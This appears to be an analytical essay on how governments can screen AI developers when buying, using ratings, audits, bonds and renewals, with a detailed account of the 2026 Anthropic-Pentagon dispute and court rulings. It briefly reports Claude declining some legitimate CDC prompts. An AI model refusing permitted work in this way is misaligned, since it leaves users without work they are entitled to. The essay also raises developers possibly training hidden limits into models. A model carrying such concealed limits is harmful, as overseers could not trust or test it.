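Before making larger awards, American contracting officers must consult ratings on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory". Fewer than 2% of contractors received either of the two lowest ratings in each year from 2015, according to *CPARS Benchmarking and Trends* (2023) by HigherGov, a company that sells procurement data. Suppose 60% of developers are careless, including all of the 2% with poor ratings. Excluding that 2% would raise the probability that a remaining developer is careful from 40% to 41%.

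Higher ratings may even go to contractors that perform worse. USAID OIG's *USAID's Award Oversight Is Insufficient To Hold Implementers Accountable for Achieving Results* (2019), a report by the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency, compared a sample of contracts with their intended results. It found that none was rated below satisfactory. Contracts that missed their targets averaged 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for those that met them. The contractor that delivered a tenth of what it had promised received a 4.5. Only 35 contracts had both ratings and measurable results, and the contractors had reported the results themselves, so the reversal could be chance. Even so, it is hard to see how an official could have used these scores to pick out the weak performers.

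Many ratings are also missing or late. An estimated 28% of the aid agency's contracts had no rating on file. DoD OIG's *Summary of Audits on Assessing Contractor Performance* (2017) examined 238 Defense Department reports and found that officials had completed 83 late, by an average of 73 days, and had not followed the rules in 200. The written explanations often did not justify the ratings. However, the department completed 74% of its reports on time in 2016, up from 21% in 2008.

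The buyer's own officials have reasons to give every contractor a middling rating, which pools good contractors with bad ones. A contractor that dislikes its rating can dispute it, negotiate and finally appeal. Officials also now have to justify any rating above "satisfactory" in more detail, which is apparently why top ratings have fallen sharply, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. One aid contractor complained to Devex, a news service on international development, that it had received warm written praise but only a "satisfactory" rating.

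Congress considered replacing the Pentagon's contractor ratings with a list of negative events (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes ‘Negative-Only’ Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*). The final defence act for 2026 left the change out, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. A list of failures would distinguish between contractors better than identical ratings do, but for AI it would count against the developers that look for failures and report them. The standard headings listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors*, such as quality, cost, timeliness and business relations, also omit candour. An official could record candour under "other applicable factors", with the date of each failure, who found it and when the developer reported it.

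### Newcomers, new models and new staff

Rewarding a track record puts firms without one at a disadvantage. New sellers may have to accept a loss to establish themselves, according to Olken's *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*. A rich newcomer can afford this more easily than a careful one with little cash. *FY26 NDAA*, by the law firm Taft, describes past-performance requirements as a historical barrier to Pentagon contracts. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to issue guidance that lets officials count commercial work and use other methods of evaluation where a requirement has little precedent, according to GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA*. This should help AI developers, since most have more private customers than public ones, but private customers seldom publish what went wrong.

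Acea gave each newcomer the average rating of the firms it was bidding against. The rule is fair to honest entrants, but it gives a contractor with a poor record a reason to start again under another name. If the average is 90, a firm rated 60 gains 30 points by setting up a new company. An agency can make this harder by asking who owns and manages each bidder and attaching the record to those people as well.

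Even an accurate record of an AI developer's work may be out of date. The Pentagon allows officials 120 days after a rating period to file their report, so one that is 73 days late arrives more than six months after the period ends. By then the developer may have replaced the model and lost the engineers who tested it. The record may also cover a different kind of product, such as a translation tool. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* notes that vendors hired to build something new often have no long record on that application, and that ordinary pre-qualification is poor at finding the capable ones. The Center asks whether contracts tied to benchmarks would let governments switch suppliers as the technology changes, but leaves the question open because the benchmarks may also change too quickly.

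A developer's fault-reporting habits probably last longer than its error rates. If a developer told three earlier customers about serious faults within days, its next model may be better or worse, but the firm has shown that it has people who look for faults and managers who let them report what they find. An agency could ask those customers directly, and check again after a merger or change of leadership.

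### Renewal as a test

An agency can also build its own record of a developer by buying in stages. A faker expects to make 5 from a single contract worth 120. If the agency splits it into a pilot worth 40 and a rollout worth 80, each with its own audit and its own penalty of 100, faking loses 35 on the pilot and would lose another 15 on the rollout. Careful developers also make less, 80 in total instead of 100, if they have to satisfy the auditors twice.

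The promise of renewal can instead give a careless developer a reason to upgrade. On a one-year contract worth 100, it would lose 20 by upgrading, so it doesn't sign. If a clean audit brings a second year, and its testing then costs only 20, as a careful developer's does, it makes 80 that year and 60 over the two years, so it signs and upgrades. Much the same may have happened in Rome, where contractors expected many more auctions. Renewal therefore gives the agency a better supplier, but the agency still can't tell which developers were careful from the start.

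The threat of losing a renewal has to be believable. *VA Says Incumbency No Longer Guarantees Contract Renewals* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Department of Veterans Affairs official warned technology contractors that they could lose future work if they did not support the department's AI and modernisation plans. A careless developer can meet that condition as easily as a careful one.

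The aid agency's history shows how such threats weaken. USAID OIG scored 81 awards, including grants as well as contracts. Nearly a third had their funding changed, with an average increase of 44%, and were extended by about a year, although the expected results hardly changed. Of 50 officials who answered a questionnaire, 43 reported pressure over their decisions, including demands to extend contracts and not to end them for poor performance. An agency could protect its officials from this pressure by writing the condition into the contract, so that the option to renew lapses unless the developer has passed its audit and reported its serious failures on time.

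### Choosing among the devices

The devices differ in what they reveal and in who bears the cost.

| Device | What it reveals | Who bears the cost | How a careless developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of contracts | Whether the developer expects to profit under inspection | The agency, through small jobs and wider margins | By expanding the small job later |
| Points for openness | How cheaply it can open its records | The agency, through a higher price | By promising access and then stalling |
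| Bond | Whether it expects to pass, and how easily it can raise money | Mostly small developers | By treating the bond as a business expense when audits are rare |
| Warranty | How often it expects discovered errors | The developer, which may raise its price | By disputing errors or making them hard to find |
| Track record | How it behaved on earlier work | Newcomers, and the officials who write the reports | By working to the rated items, contesting ratings or changing its name |

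Of the three, a choice of contracts depends least on a developer's wealth or age, so it is the best way to find careful developers that are small or new. But it needs a good audit and enough harmless work to offer. A track record would be cheaper if officials rated developers honestly. At present, an American agency would learn more by calling a developer's earlier customers than by reading the developer's federal ratings.

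The agency could also accept one device in place of another. A developer with a documented history of reporting its failures might qualify without a bond, one with no history might post a bond, and one with neither history nor money might start with a small audited job. Careless developers would look for the easiest way to qualify, which for a rich one is the bond, so the auditors should look more closely at firms that choose it. Suppose the contract is worth 100, a bond of 100 replaces the penalty, and a faker who is caught loses both. Raising the detection rate for those firms from 50% to 70% would then raise a faker's expected loss from 100 to 140. A careful firm would lose only the time it spends with the auditors, provided they make no more mistakes than before.

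## Will governments use such terms to favour careful developers?

A screen selects suppliers for whatever the buyer rewards, and the buyer may not reward care. Suppose 10,000 people make genuine claims worth $2,000 each to the benefits agency. A careful developer's claim reader wrongly rejects 4% of them, and a careless developer's rejects 8%. The careless system saves the agency $800,000 unless the extra 400 claimants it rejects appeal. Officials whose managers judge them on spending could understand the audit report and still prefer the careless developer.

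Governments are more likely to reward careful suppliers when failures hurt the buyer. The Pentagon, for instance, turned to outside cybersecurity assessments because careless contractors were putting its own information at risk. But it also wants AI it can use without asking the supplier's permission, and in 2026 it excluded Anthropic for refusing to sell on those terms.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

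The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the court record, from which these facts mostly come. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used the model.

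In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

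Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He did not think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

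Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

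About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

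### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one in California and the other the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because one of the laws sends all challenges there. The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court considered one company's financial losses less serious than having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts' later rulings also reached opposite results.

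| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a system |
| Was the government punishing speech? | Yes | No |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government |

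In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also noted that nobody disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

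The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't change a copy the military already has, but it trains every new version, and the majority pointed out that the Pentagon can't use old ones indefinitely. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

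Much depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Almost any software company does that to its own product. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deceptive sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions that the government dislikes.

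On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until it does, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

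### What a refusal reveals

A military buyer has good reason to want a tool that works whenever it is needed. A crew defending a ship against missiles may have seconds to act and can't stop to interpret a usage policy. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

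Refusals can hinder government users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. The Pentagon's position can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove the politicians who decide how to use a weapon but not a supplier's executives.

These are strong reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to call a supplier a security risk. After Lin's findings, the remaining worry is that a developer could train hidden limits into its next model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority spoke of an unpredictable model and a "fundamental black box". That description fits every developer's model. Excluding a developer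 that announces its limits would not stop another from hiding its own. The risk of hidden limits is a good reason to test each new version before use, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers already did with Claude.

A supplier can refuse a use because it has been careful. An engineer who has tested a crane only up to 20 tonnes shouldn't certify it for 40. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on similar grounds, citing how Anthropic's models behave and fail.

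Refusing was also expensive, and buyers have little reason to believe a signal that isn't. But it is less clear what Anthropic's refusal signalled. The company said that giving up the limits would contradict its values, and a moral objection is not evidence of good testing. A firm might also refuse because it wants to please its staff or its private customers. The buyer could learn more by asking which test results support each limit and what result would lead the supplier to lift it. A developer worried about reliability should be able to answer, while one with a moral objection would have to say that no result would change its mind.

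A term on permitted use can offset some of the benefit of a good audit clause by driving away careful developers. In the earlier example, all 40 careful developers and six of the 60 careless ones signed the audit clause, so 87% of the signers were careful. If the buyer adds an "any lawful use" term and half of the careful developers refuse it, the signers are 20 careful developers and six careless ones. The careful share falls to 77%, and the buyer has half as many careful developers to choose from. If the buyer keeps the use term but drops the audit clause, the 20 careful developers are joined by all 60 careless ones, and only 25% of the signers are careful.

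Nobody knows how many careful developers would refuse the term. A firm might accept it because it trusts the military to stay within what the model can do. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, reportedly with a "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

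### What other developers learned

Any supplier that refuses a term may lose the contract, but Anthropic also faced a ban on doing business with any military contractor, even on work unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

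A large enough threat of exclusion can discourage a developer from admitting its product's limits, which is part of behaving well under scrutiny. Suppose a developer discovers that its model is unreliable for one of the buyer's planned uses. If it says nothing, it faces a 10% chance of a failure that would lose it 300, an expected loss of 30. If it speaks up and the buyer only moves that piece of work to another firm, it loses 20, so it speaks up. If speaking up also carries a 5% chance of an exclusion that would lose it 1,000, its expected loss from speaking up rises to 70, so it keeps quiet.

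The two courts disagree about what caused the punishment. The D.C. Circuit attributes it to the refusal to sign, while Lin attributes it to the publicity, since the Pentagon kept negotiating in private. A lawyer who took both rulings seriously would advise a client to raise problems early and privately, and then sign. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* also suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes. That would make things harder for other public buyers, such as a city that can't test a model itself and learns about its limits partly from the developer's public statements.

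Henderson saw a similar problem for Anthropic's replacement, which must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA argues that the ruling means the government could use the law to coerce companies in procurement.

By its own estimate, Anthropic also faced billions in losses after openly stating its restrictions, far more than the $4.6 million that MORSECORP settled for after overstating its security score. Two such different cases can't establish a pattern, but a developer deciding whether to hide a weakness or announce a limit might well notice the contrast.

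### How much the government's business is worth

An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years brings in an average of at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the agreement began, to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At $25 million a quarter, the agreement's share of that revenue would have fallen from about 1.8% to 0.15%. A term that drove away even 0.2% of Anthropic's other business would then cost it more revenue than the agreement brought in.

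If a contract stays the same size while the supplier grows, the buyer loses bargaining power. An agency should therefore settle its audit rights at the start, when the developer still wants the work. Terms also have more influence on ordinary vendors. For example, a $1 million contract is a fifth of annual sales for a firm that sells $5 million of claim readers a year.

The designation threatened much more of Anthropic's business than one agreement. The company feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue in total. Even $2 billion would be 20 times what the agreement paid in a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with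 the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

The California court struck down Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which it called a secondary boycott, so the government can't count on using that threat again. The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain still puts pressure on contractors. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

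Exclusion would be too severe a penalty for enforcing a reporting deadline. No sensible official will cut a developer off from the defence industry for filing an incident report two days late, and the developer knows this. For everyday failures, the agency needs penalties it would be willing to use, such as withholding a payment or declining to renew the contract.

### When federal terms spread to other buyers

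A government can influence more of the market than it buys from directly. Tillipman describes an Energy Department contract clause on "unbiased AI principles" that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Contractors also pass on terms without being told to, because a supplier's failure can make their own assurances to the government false. A model developer may therefore have to meet federal terms without signing a federal contract. But the Energy Department's clause, like the "any lawful use" term, rewards something other than careful testing.

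Accessibility rules show how a purchasing standard can reach private customers. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other public bodies and companies began asking for the same documents. Most vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every copy than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies.

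AI developers may make the opposite choice. Anthropic already had a separate model for national security customers, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions on use and a monitoring system that could not intervene. If a federal buyer demanded better test records or safeguards, a developer could likewise provide them only for its government model. Requirements that apply to the whole firm, such as an audit of how it handles incidents, are harder to confine to one product.

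Smaller buyers can gain influence by acting together. Suppose honest testing would cost a vendor of claim readers $500,000. No vendor would spend that to win a $50,000 contract from one city. If 30 cities refused to buy without test results, the vendor would risk losing $1.5 million of business and would probably do the testing. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 members, so only one in 20 would need to refuse, but at present they share paperwork more than they combine their buying power.

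Large private customers have more influence over the biggest developers, and Tsoy models how their demand affects what a developer spends on safety. The provider of an AI model first decides how much safety training to do. Each customer firm then bargains with it over the fee, adds safety training of its own and competes with the other firms for consumers. Only the customer firms lose money directly from accidents, through damaged reputations or fines, but the provider can charge more for a safer model because it is worth more to them.

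Suppose extra safety training would save customers a total of $100 million, and the provider can bargain for 40% of that in fees. It will spend up to $40 million on the training, although spending up to $100 million would be worthwhile overall. A group of banks with another $50 million at risk would raise the provider's limit to $60 million, while an agency with $1 million at risk would raise it by $400,000. These figures are only a simple illustration of the bargaining in the model.

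Adding training data also brings diminishing returns. In Tsoy's formula, the avoidable cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of training data. If the power is one half, halving that cost takes four times as much data, and halving it again takes 16 times the original amount. Examples from a customer's own work count for more than the provider's general ones. An agency that contributed realistic test claims, with personal details removed, might therefore get more safety for its money than one that only demanded a better model.

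In the model, competition generally leads customer firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, because each gains by having fewer accidents than its rivals. A benefits agency lacks this incentive, since claimants who dislike its software can't take their claims elsewhere. The model also covers only everyday errors, so it doesn't show whether customers would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

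### Why a government buyer may have to give way

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but few companies make the most advanced models. In April 2026, weeks after the designations, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it around the same time. Lin took this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. A developer could also conclude that the government will forgive a lot if the model is good enough.

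The Pentagon also gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Hegseth expected the company to keep serving it for up to six months. The Pentagon would therefore depend for months on a supplier it calls a security threat. If switching suppliers would cost the benefits agency $3 million, its developer can refuse any request the agency values at less than that. Officials can reduce this cost by insisting on standard data formats and testing a second supplier each year, though these measures also cost money.

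Introductory offers make it easier for agencies to become dependent on a supplier. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their AI tools for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. Agencies got useful software for almost nothing, but a supplier loses little if an agency cancels a $1 contract. GSA's new clause would cap the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 cents. When the introductory year ends, staff have built their work around the tool, and the agency must negotiate price and audit access together. It would do better to settle the renewal terms before accepting the offer.

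### Could voluntary testing become a condition of sale?

Because most agencies can't assess advanced models themselves, Tillipman expects the voluntary testing framework in the June 2026 executive order to influence procurement. Under the order, a developer may ask whether the government considers its model a "covered frontier model". The developer may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

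Developers clearly influenced the order. The White House cancelled the first signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. Twelve days later the president signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. It still contained a statement that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order.

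Agencies could nonetheless require anyone who wants to sell to them to participate. Congress could write this requirement into law, as it did for accessibility. Or the president's budget office could tell agencies to ask for participation, and each agency could then put it into its contracts. The Energy Department already treats compliance with its "unbiased AI" principles as material to whether a contractor wins an award and gets paid. A national security memorandum issued within days of the June order goes further, directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with its AI policies.

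A single contracting officer could also start by giving bidders a better score for taking part. At first this would set some bidders apart, but once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make it a minimum requirement with little political difficulty. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance from the budget office, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and only later became law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certificates took 15 years to get from a 2010 executive order on sensitive information to a requirement in contracts, partly because contractors resisted. Tillipman observes that suppliers rarely stop selling to the government and usually fight over the terms instead.

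The framework could spread beyond federal agencies. The order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help states, cities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Those buyers might then also look for developers that participate in the framework.

Outsiders can't yet see what taking part involves, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Meanwhile, the government has used other means to get developers to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October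 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

Even if participation were a condition of sale, it would do little to separate careful developers from careless ones, because lending the government a model for 30 days is about the same burden for both. It may be harder for a small firm than for a large one, however careful the small firm is. The order also lets officials decide case by case who sees an assessment, so a contracting officer may know only that the developer took part.
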